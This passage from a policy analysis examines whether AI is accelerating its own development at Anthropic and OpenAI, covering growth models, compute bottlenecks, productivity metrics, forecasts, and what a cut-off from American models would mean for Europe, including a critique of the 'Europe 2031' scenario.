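| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 12 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 12 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 12 months | 27.6 months |

When λ exceeds β by 0.3, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take just over five years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real technology can do that, so λ must fall or β must rise at some level of capability. The dispute is whether that level is far above today's models or close to them.

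*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same comparison as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. The number doesn't depend on any particular level of ability, so a laboratory could cross the threshold before anyone noticed faster progress. A laboratory could also progress very fast with a number below 1 by buying more computers every year.

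### Why computing can stop the acceleration

AI researchers need chips as well as labour, because they test their ideas by training models. Suppose a team needs 21 days to prepare an experiment and 7 days to run it. If AI makes the preparation ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 28 days to about 9, and the team works about three times as fast. Even if unlimited AI labour cut the preparation time to zero, the experiment would still take 7 days to run, so the team could work at most four times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic acknowledges that it applies to its own work.

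In the model, λ falls towards zero as chips become the bottleneck, because extra AI labour no longer produces extra experiments. β doesn't fall with it, so growth begins to slow however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Buying more chips would help, but progress would then depend on growth in an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues also model a slower loop through the economy, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. That loop needs data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

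Nobody knows how tightly computing power limits recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models. An attempt to estimate how far extra labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allotted to Astra-class models in one kind of training work fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers used more chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other work waiting for computing power, which is a small piece of evidence that chips were scarce.

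Better software can loosen the limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs, but many known improvements work best in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model's capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is software quality and T is training computing. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the capability, and raising it further has no effect. They add that researchers may have found this kind of improvement only because their supply of chips kept growing, and that they might have looked for other kinds if the supply had been fixed.

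AI may also speed up only part of the work and produce a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%. Even making it free cuts the total by only half, which is the most AI could save. AI is most likely to help first with processes where a computer can check the result immediately, such as making code run faster. A new model design is harder to check. Acceleration could therefore be limited to programming, mathematics and similar fields while progress elsewhere stays slow.

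### What AI does inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure covers only lines of production code, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when throwaway scripts are included. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

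The overstatement could be large. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of the code changes but raised output by only about 46%. Anthropic's staff work on different problems with better models, so their gain may well be larger. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how fast the whole company works. Anthropic also reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

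In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. As Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.)

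No part of the measured work reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as the level at which an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without anyone's help. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages.

The index shows how the company divides its work, but it doesn't directly measure the effect on speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and the tasks Claude leads now took no time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower because supervising Claude takes time.

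OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. The company uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

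OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This counts every eight hours that an agent runs as one workday, so an agent that runs for 24 hours adds three workdays, whatever it achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise says the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but it also had much more computing power by then.

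### How much faster is research?

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people may not have considered the question carefully. METR's review of the company's earlier risk report also warned that answers to such surveys are hard to calibrate. In METR's own survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

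Anthropic's tests avoid this problem but measure narrower skills. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without changing what it does. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speedups in real training, since they depend on how inefficient the original code was. The task also has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check, which suits current AI especially well.

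Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At those rates, Claude would make the better choice more often than researchers only if the researchers took wrong turns in at least about two-thirds of cases.

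The results on whole projects are mixed. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

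*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used expert judgement instead of a numerical score. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's safety project suggests that agents do much better when someone else has already decided what counts as success.

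Two other findings from September 2026 point to a modest overall effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's technical report, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that could be attributed to AI. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's report shows success rates generally rising from January to July, but its researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, and those choices can change as people learn what agents do well.

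A fourfold gain in researchers' output may less than double the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries are around a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort and computing the rest, four times as much labour raises total effort by a factor of 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.6. The laboratories' employees can therefore be right about their own gains in output even though their companies as a whole have sped up much less.

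### Task lengths and METR's ceiling

METR measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic's summary of the results, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. This length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also put the doubling time at four to four and a half months.

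If models could do 12-hour tasks in March 2026 and the length doubles every four months, they would be able to do tasks that take a 40-hour working week by about October 2026 and a working month by the summer of 2027. With the older seven-month doubling, they would reach week-long tasks in the spring of 2027 and month-long tasks in the late spring of 2028. The slower rate delays month-long tasks by only about a year because task length grows exponentially at either rate.

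METR estimated that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, which it said was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Because this estimate is a lower bound, it can't show whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed since then. Longer tasks are expensive to build because someone has to pay skilled people to do them first.

A long task horizon is also weaker evidence of automated research than it sounds. An agent that fails half of its 12-hour tasks needs someone to find the failures, although Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, whereas a researcher often has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake.

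### Who does the measuring

Anthropic and OpenAI produced nearly all the evidence about what happens inside their laboratories, and they gain from appearing close to a breakthrough. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its June report days after filing confidentially to go public, and that critics have accused the company of "doom marketing". Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion at the time. An investor who believes that Claude will soon improve itself should be willing to pay more for the shares.

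The companies also have reason to understate their progress, since stronger claims could bring stricter regulation. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown at the same time as the company reported its research gains. Anthropic published several results that weaken its own case, such as the 20% figure for moments when researchers had chosen well. The reports therefore look more like selective evidence than invention, but outsiders can't see what the companies left out.

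Some of the measurements also depend on the models they are meant to assess. Claude judged whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded and whether Claude's proposed next steps were better than people's. OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify its agents' successes. If newer models write in a style that the judge prefers, their scores can rise even if their work hasn't improved.

Outside checks may become easier. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. With that access, they could take their own sample of projects and ask independent experts to rate them.

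### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available numbers into a rough test of whether progress is already accelerating itself. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1 for that to be the case.

The return to research is λ divided by β. When growth is steady, this equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The response of capability to software is about 6.5, so making software 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. To pass the test, a laboratory must therefore gain more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, in research effort from each extra point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching to the newer model made its research more than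 about 15% more productive.

No study has directly measured how much each point raises researchers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering. If AI has since quadrupled researchers' productivity, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised it by about 9%. That is well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold estimate very likely too high.

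The result is sensitive to the inputs. In the highest estimate they list, software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But the 9% gain is in researchers' own output. If labour makes up a third of research effort, each point adds only about 3% to the total, which is below even the lower threshold.

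An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise in the effect of each point. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those brought a 19% gain, or about 6% after adjusting for labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Another weakness of the calculation is that the staff estimate concerned Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

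They also suggest estimating the missing quantity from spending. Older studies imply that one more index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30% more AI labour. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by AI labour's share of research spending. To reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if a point is worth 30%, and nearly all of it if a point is worth 15%.

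The laboratories don't publish that share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It must therefore have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days.

Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because most advances come from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. People could concentrate on setting directions, a small part of the work, and each person would direct far more research. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but a weaker argument that the speed-up would sustain itself. If setting directions is 5% of the work and AI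 does the rest instantly, research can become 20 times as fast, but it stays at that speed unless AI takes over part of the remaining 5% or people get faster at it.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its June report, forecast whether an AI system could build its successor unaided. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) forecast whether the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips with better software, would triple by 2029. Both forecasts appear in Cunningham and colleagues' review of the evidence.

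A September 28, 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, discusses when AI could carry out research projects that take months. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years* reports that the paper bases its date on tentative extrapolations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) under a very demanding standard, which requires AI to do better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

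| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI does tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI automates research projects that take months | Possibly by mid-2028 |
| Clark | AI could build its own successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR pilot study, experts | Effective computing grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
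| METR pilot study, superforecasters | Effective computing grows three times as fast | 8% by 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2047 |

Clark's 60% and the experts' 20% could both be reasonable, because AI might become able to build its successor by the end of 2028 without tripling the speed of progress if experiments still took as long as before. The AGI dates are even less comparable, because a system could automate AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer or architect at their work.

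The early dates come largely from people at the leading laboratories, who know things that outsiders don't but work at companies whose value depends on rapid progress. Clark and Pachocki also helped to write the September paper, so it isn't independent support for their companies' forecasts. As for the later dates, the METR study is more than a year old, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

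### Measurements that could settle the dispute

To show whether AI is speeding up its own development, a laboratory's progress has to be compared with its growth in staff and computing. The laboratories are hiring people and buying chips, and either could explain faster progress. Suppose a laboratory's staff and computing both triple in 2026 and again in 2027. If the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of three in the first year and six in the second, AI is probably the reason for the acceleration. If it falls by a factor of three in both years, AI may be useful, but it isn't making progress accelerate.

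Outsiders can't do this calculation today because they lack reliable figures for how much computing power was used to train most models released since 2024, and for how the laboratories divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish these numbers, which would reveal little about how any particular model works.

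A laboratory could learn more by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous model to others, and giving every team the same number of chips. After three months, outside experts would rate the results without knowing which model each team had used. If the two models were one index point apart, the difference in results between the two groups could be compared directly with the 15% threshold. The experiment would need many teams, because research results vary by far more than 15% from one team to the next.

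An easier test would be for managers at the laboratories to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would barely help, plentiful AI labour won't help much either, and the supply of chips is the limit on progress. If it would help almost as much as doubling both, the case for a coming acceleration is much stronger. These estimates would still be insiders' opinions, but they would address the point on which the forecasts differ most.

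## How would recursive self-improvement change the effect of a cut-off?

Recursive self-improvement would make a long cut-off much more harmful to European model developers, because American developers' lead would keep growing during the cut-off. A cut-off of a few weeks would still do little harm at first. But if American laboratories kept their strongest models for their own researchers, Europe could fall behind even without a cut-off.

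### The argument and its premises

The argument is that better models speed up AI research, and the companies that own those models benefit first, so their lead over everyone else grows. On this argument, if Europe loses access now, it can't catch up later.

AI seems to speed up research at the leading laboratories, though probably by less than their staff believe. The laboratories also benefit from their new models before customers do. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, but the public could not buy a comparable model until June.

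A follower keeps learning from the leader and from open-weight models, so recursive self-improvement would widen the lead only if the follower still improved more slowly. The evidence on whether the follower would be slower is mixed.

The claim that Europe couldn't return is the weakest. A developer that loses a tool for a year and then gets it back has lost some progress but can work at its old pace again. The damage lasts if the developer's own models are its main research tool, since a weaker model helps build a weaker successor. It also lasts if engineers and investors have left.

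The conclusion does not need all of the premises. American companies could increase their lead just by adding chips faster than European ones, even if AI never helped with research. The argument also does not require AI that works without people. A large gap would harm European industry even if the gap never grew. But "now or never" makes sense only if Europe could not catch up later.

### Two years at different speeds

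Suppose a leading laboratory uses AI to do research at 1.5 times the pace possible without AI. A follower that can use the leader's released models works at 1.3 times the pace possible without AI, and a follower without access to them works at 1.1 times. After two years, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 3 years without AI, compared with 2.6 years for the follower with access and 2.2 years for the follower without it.

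In general, if the leader works at speed v<sub>L</sub> and the follower at v<sub>F</sub>, the leader's lead grows by (v<sub>L</sub> − v<sub>F</sub>) × T years of ordinary progress in T years. The follower's lag in calendar time grows by (1 − v<sub>F</sub>/v<sub>L</sub>) × T years. Both increases add to any initial gap.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Progress the leader gains in two years | Added lag in calendar time |
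|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 (with access) | 0.4 years | 3 months |
| 1.5 | 1.1 (without access) | 0.8 years | 6 months |
| 5 | 3 (with access) | 4 years | 10 months |
| 5 | 1.5 (without access) | 7 years | 17 months |

Two years of access are worth 0.4 years of ordinary progress to a European developer at the lower speeds and 3 years at the higher speeds. During a 17-month lag, a laboratory working at five times the ordinary pace makes about seven years of ordinary progress.

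These speeds are illustrative. The 1.5 is close to what would result from a fourfold gain in researchers' output if labour makes up a third of research effort. Nobody has observed a laboratory working at 5. The speed of 1.1 without access may also be too low, because the follower could still use an open-weight model that is only months behind. If the follower could work at 1.25 with that model, two years of access would add just 0.1 years of progress.

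An 18-day cut-off sets the follower back 3.6 days of ordinary progress at the lower speeds, which hardly matters, and 27 days at the higher speeds. Once the follower is back at three times the ordinary pace, that 27-day loss makes it about 9 days late to each later milestone.

### If laboratories keep their best models

The example assumes that the leader sells models nearly as good as the ones it uses. Suppose instead that it keeps its best models for its own researchers, and that access to its released models lets a follower make 2 years of progress per year rather than 3. The leader still makes 5, and a follower without access 1.5. Over two years, the leader gains 6 years on the follower with access and 7 on the one without. Access is then worth one year of progress, down from three, and the leader gains the other six years whether or not the US restricts access.

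Ownership would matter more than export rules for models that nobody sells. To benefit from them, a European government would need a stake in a leading laboratory or a good laboratory of its own. Export law could still affect Europeans who work inside American laboratories, since the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

American laboratories need revenue to pay for chips, which gives them a strong reason to keep selling access to their models. Anthropic's newest models bring in most of its revenue, so withholding them would soon hurt its sales. A laboratory would withhold its best model for long only if it expected to gain more from faster research than from customers, or if it feared misuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

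A shortage of chips could have a similar effect. Daan Juijn, a co-author of *Europe 2031*, says in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that American providers would have very little incentive to keep serving Europe if computing power became very scarce. This is probably an overstatement, because a company short of chips serves whoever pays most, and a bank in Frankfurt can pay as much as one in Chicago. But if a laboratory gains more from using the chips for its own research than from selling access, customers everywhere will get less computing power.

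### Slowing, steady and self-sustaining progress

The effect of a lag also depends on whether research keeps accelerating. Suppose a European developer is six months behind an American one but has the same staff and chips. In the model from the previous section, software quality doubles in the first year. After that, each doubling can take longer than the last, the same time, or less time. The table shows how many times as much computing the European developer would need to match the American one at each point.

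| Time since the start | Slowing progress | Steady progress | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 22 |

The lag is six months in every cell, and the outer columns assume that λ and β differ by 0.3. The 22 is not a forecast, because the model reaches infinity about four months later and no real technology can. But it shows that if progress accelerates, the gap in quality widens even when the lag stays constant. The effect of even a short delay can grow large. One month lost in the first year leaves the American software 7% better at the end of that year and more than twice as good after five years.

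CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options from a Brussels think tank, describes futures that roughly match the three columns. In "Plateau", Europe closes the capability gap as progress slows. In "Big AI", progress continues at today's pace but a few companies dominate. In "Takeoff", AI automates its own development. The next table compares a cut-off of a few weeks with one of two years or more.

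| World and cut-off | Model developers | Product builders | Industrial users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing, short | Days of delay | Retesting with another model | Almost no effect |
| Slowing, long | New customers and a shrinking gap | Weaker products for a year or so | A small loss that fades |
| Steady speed-up, short | Days of delay | Retesting and some lost sales | Almost no effect |
| Steady speed-up, long | New customers, but months of extra lag | A growing disadvantage against American rivals | A loss that grows each year |
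| Self-sustaining, short | A delay that matters more later | Failing products and lost customers | Stoppages where AI runs the work |
| Self-sustaining, long | Little chance of catching up unaided | Loss of most export markets | A large loss, after some delay |

A long cut-off could help Mistral if AI progress slowed. Mistral would have the American labs' European customers to itself while its models approached the American ones in capability, and many of those customters might stay when access returned. If AI progress became self-accelerating, the effect would reverse. Mistral would still gain the customers, but the revenue from them would pay for a shrinking share of the capabilities the leading labs had.

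For industrial users, the rough estimate used earlier is a loss of 0.2% of output in the first year, growing with the square of the gap between models. If the gap halves every year, the total loss over three years is about 0.26% of a year's output. If it widens by the same amount every year, the total is 2.8%, and if it doubles every year, 4.2%. In the fourth year alone, the loss is 3.2% if the gap widens steadily and 12.8% if it doubles each year. Factories take years to adopt new technology, so the loss would reach carmakers later than software companies.

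### A story about European decline

The best-known version of the argument is *Europe 2031*, a work of fiction published on June 11, 2026. It follows Caroline Dubois, a European Commission official, and Christian Vogt, a German founder in California. *Europe 2031* presents everything up to June 2026 as fact, except the two characters' own lives. The story after that date features three invented companies: Atlas, the American leader; Helios, the European champion; and Zimo, the leading Chinese developer.

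Europe 2031's *About* (2026) lists seven authors. Juijn and Alex Petropoulos work at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that paid for the website and translation. Stan van Baarsen, Lily Stelling and Philip Fox work on AI policy or governance. Judith Dada is a partner in a venture capital fund, and Michiel Bakker works at MIT and does research at Google DeepMind. They wrote in a personal capacity and took no money from the AI industry, but Google DeepMind would still be an obvious partner for the data centres that the authors want. They say the storyline describes a kind of future that is plausible enough to take very seriously, but isn't a prediction.

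In the story, American laboratories use their own models to build the next ones, and training costs rise so fast that even the fourth- and fifth-placed American companies fall behind. Meanwhile, Europe commits its critical public services to European AI. In 2027 Zimo publishes the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, criminals use it, and the public bodies that had switched to weaker European defences pay ransoms. The US and China then ban open-weight frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American ones.

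Europe loses access in stages, first through late releases, then through a ban on the alternatives, and finally through rationing. By 2029 computing power is so scarce that the US government rations access by country, and most of Europe gets half its previous allocation from American clouds. European growth falls behind, American AI companies buy struggling carmakers, and in 2031 Washington demands control of ASML.

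Helios stays about a year and a half behind Atlas. A lag of that length meant one generation of models in 2023 but means many by 2028, the same effect as in the last column of the table above. Oddly, Helios keeps pace while richer American companies fall behind. The story attributes this to new European investors and loyal staff, but if being ahead helps a company get further ahead, Helios should slip too.

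Since June, some of the developments feared in the scenario have happened early. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, points out that the US government issued the Anthropic order within two days of the story's publication, whereas in the story Washington blocks frontier models from Europe only in 2029. In October China proposed licences for exporting the weights of its strongest models, eight months before the ban in the story, although a licence is much milder. The story was too gloomy about Mistral. Christian expects the company to sell itself to SpaceX or turn to consulting, either of which he sees as "the end of european frontier ai". Instead, Mistral raised €3 billion and released Large 4, which trails the leaders by months rather than a year and a half.

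Europe 2031's main recommendation is to build data centres. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Europe's capacity would grow tenfold, from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 21, but would still be barely more than 5% of the total. Europe 2031 proposes a share of 15%, or about 55 gigawatts, which Europe would build partly with American companies in exchange for guaranteed access.

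*Europe 2031* also recommends a coalition of middle powers, investment in robotics and industrial AI, a hopeful account of what AI can do for society, and labour reform on the Danish model, which makes it easier to dismiss workers but supports and retrains them. It doesn't recommend building a European rival to Claude. Juijn told Science|Business that Europe should assume it has lost that competition "by default", though he would still fund research into new kinds of model.

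### Is the scenario a bet?

*Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* (Kaltheuner, July 2026) lists five assumptions behind the scenario: that AI will transform the economy within years, that the leaders' advantage is real and lasting, that the best models will enrich the companies that own them, that they will also enrich the economies that use them, and that Europe can play a key role in robotics.

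If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. They aren't independent, since AI that transforms the economy quickly would probably also enrich its owners. The warning also depends on fewer assumptions than the remedy does, because Europe could suffer from losing access even if it had no future in robotics and the laboratories never made a profit.

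She mainly disputes that the lead would last. Capabilities that first appeared at the frontier have reached other models within months, and by her account the average lag has shrunk from as much as one to two years in 2023–24 to three or four months. She argues that the scenario therefore depends on "a bet that the trend breaks". She is right that it doesn't extrapolate the trend, but her estimate of the current lag, taken from Epoch AI, uses a measure that favors the trailing models. On private tests, the lag is eight to ten months. Recursive self-improvement would also break the trend by definition, so the trend can't rule it out. Direct measurements of research speed would be better evidence for either side.

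Kaltheuner's stronger point is that the story shows what happens if Europe ignores a real danger, but not the cost of preparing for one that never comes. Running 55 gigawatts of data centres continuously would take about 480 terawatt-hours a year, more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024. Whether preparing is worth the cost depends on how likely the danger is. If it cost 1% of a year's output and prevented a loss of 10%, it would pay only if that loss were more than 10% likely.

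She also doubts that Beijing would ban open-weight models, because they are its best way to spread Chinese AI abroad. China's October proposal weakens this objection but doesn't refute it, since the government also plans automatic licences for some open-source exports.

In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, the policy analyst von Thun expects models to become interchangeable, so that slightly weaker but cheaper ones would do for most everyday work. He wants Europe to build its own. A reader replied that this approach would work well if AI became a commodity, but badly if better models brought both faster research and more money for chips. The outcome depends on facts about AI research that European governments don't control.

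Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher in foreign policy, argues on the online Effective Altruism Forum that *Europe 2031* treats competition as inevitable and hides contestable judgements in a gripping story. She thinks someone could write an equally plausible story in which imitators quickly copy new advances and export controls barely matter. She also worries that more European data centres could speed up the development of a dangerous technology.

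Another participant in the discussion argued that a race has only one ranking. In such a race, Europe's rich market, industry and skilled workers matter only if they improve its rank, and even ASML becomes a target for Washington to seize rather than an asset. Comparing AI development to a race makes sense for laboratories whose models build their successors, because a small lead there may decide who wins, but it makes much less sense for hospitals and machine-tool makers, which can prosper with the second-best model.

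The *Europe 2031* authors don't appear to have replied publicly to Kaltheuner or Weiler. A pseudonymous user told Weiler that the scenario was a fire alarm and shouldn't be judged as a fire-safety report, but that user referred to the authors as other people. The scenario's FAQ explains that they deliberately left out most other AI risks because they think Europe needs influence before it can reduce any of them. When Dada announced the scenario, she wrote that she would love people to disagree with it, because that would start a real debate about sovereignty.

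### Does being ahead help a laboratory stay ahead?

An industry has increasing returns when being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Grimm and his co-author at Silicon Continent argue that this is true of AI for now. A company with a better model can use it for research and spend the revenue on chips, while the second mover, they say, "earns nothing". Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, wrote just after the June order that building a competitive European model is "simply impossible" because the best models help to develop their successors and attract the best researchers, and because chips are scarce.

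Both articles cite rich companies that have failed to catch up. Grimm notes that Meta will spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than the $114 billion Germany spends on defence, and has offered researchers over $100 million. Meta still trails, as does Elon Musk's xAI. Ginis and colleagues also cite Microsoft.

These failures show that money alone isn't enough, but not that self-improving models are the reason, since poor management or a wrong technical choice would have the same result. Moonshot, a Chinese company, fits the theory badly. It overtook xAI's Grok 4 within months, apparently with a small fraction of the computing power. If being ahead mattered so much, Moonshot should have had even less chance of catching up than Meta.

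The lead has also changed hands. In June Google DeepMind was in third place, and Grimm cited the growing gap between it and its two main rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, as a sign of increasing returns. Four months later Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, though Anthropic soon overtook it. But all three companies are American and have enormous resources, so they could still be pulling away from everyone else together.

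The lag of open-weight models is a better test of that possibility. If the leaders worked at speed 5 and followers with access at speed 3, the lag would grow by almost five months a year. At speeds of 1.5 and 1.3, it would grow by less than two months a year. Epoch AI's average lag since January 2026 is only four months, so it is unlikely that the lag has been growing rapidly for several years. On private tests the lag is longer and has grown since early 2025, so it may be widening slowly. Lags vary so much between tests that an extra month or two a year would be hard to detect.

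Revenue supports the theory better than test scores do. Mistral's revenue is tiny compared with Anthropic's, and Anthropic can spend the difference on chips. But Mistral earns money from customers who want control of their models, so "nothing" is an exaggeration. Grimm also mentions that Google sells millions of chips to Anthropic instead of giving them to DeepMind. This is evidence against the theory, because a company that expected its own models to start improving themselves soon would probably keep the chips.

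Increasing returns therefore seem real but weak so far. They may grow stronger if AI takes over more of the research. Grimm accepts that European developers could instead catch up if progress slows.

### Why one belief leads to opposite advice

Some people who expect leads to compound want Europe to build its own laboratory before it is too late, while others think it already is. Compounding leads would make catching up more valuable but less likely, so the advice depends on which effect seems larger.

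Suppose a serious European AI laboratory costs €100 billion. If AI were an ordinary business, the laboratory might have a 60% chance of becoming worth €200 billion, for an expected value of €120 billion. With strong increasing returns, a place among the leaders might be worth €2 trillion, but the chance of getting one might be only 6%, so the expected value would still be €120 billion. Someone who estimates that chance at 10% would calculate an expected value of €200 billion and want to start at once, while someone who estimates it at 3% would calculate €60 billion and consider the project a waste. There is little evidence for either estimate, because no European laboratory has ever had €100 billion to spend.

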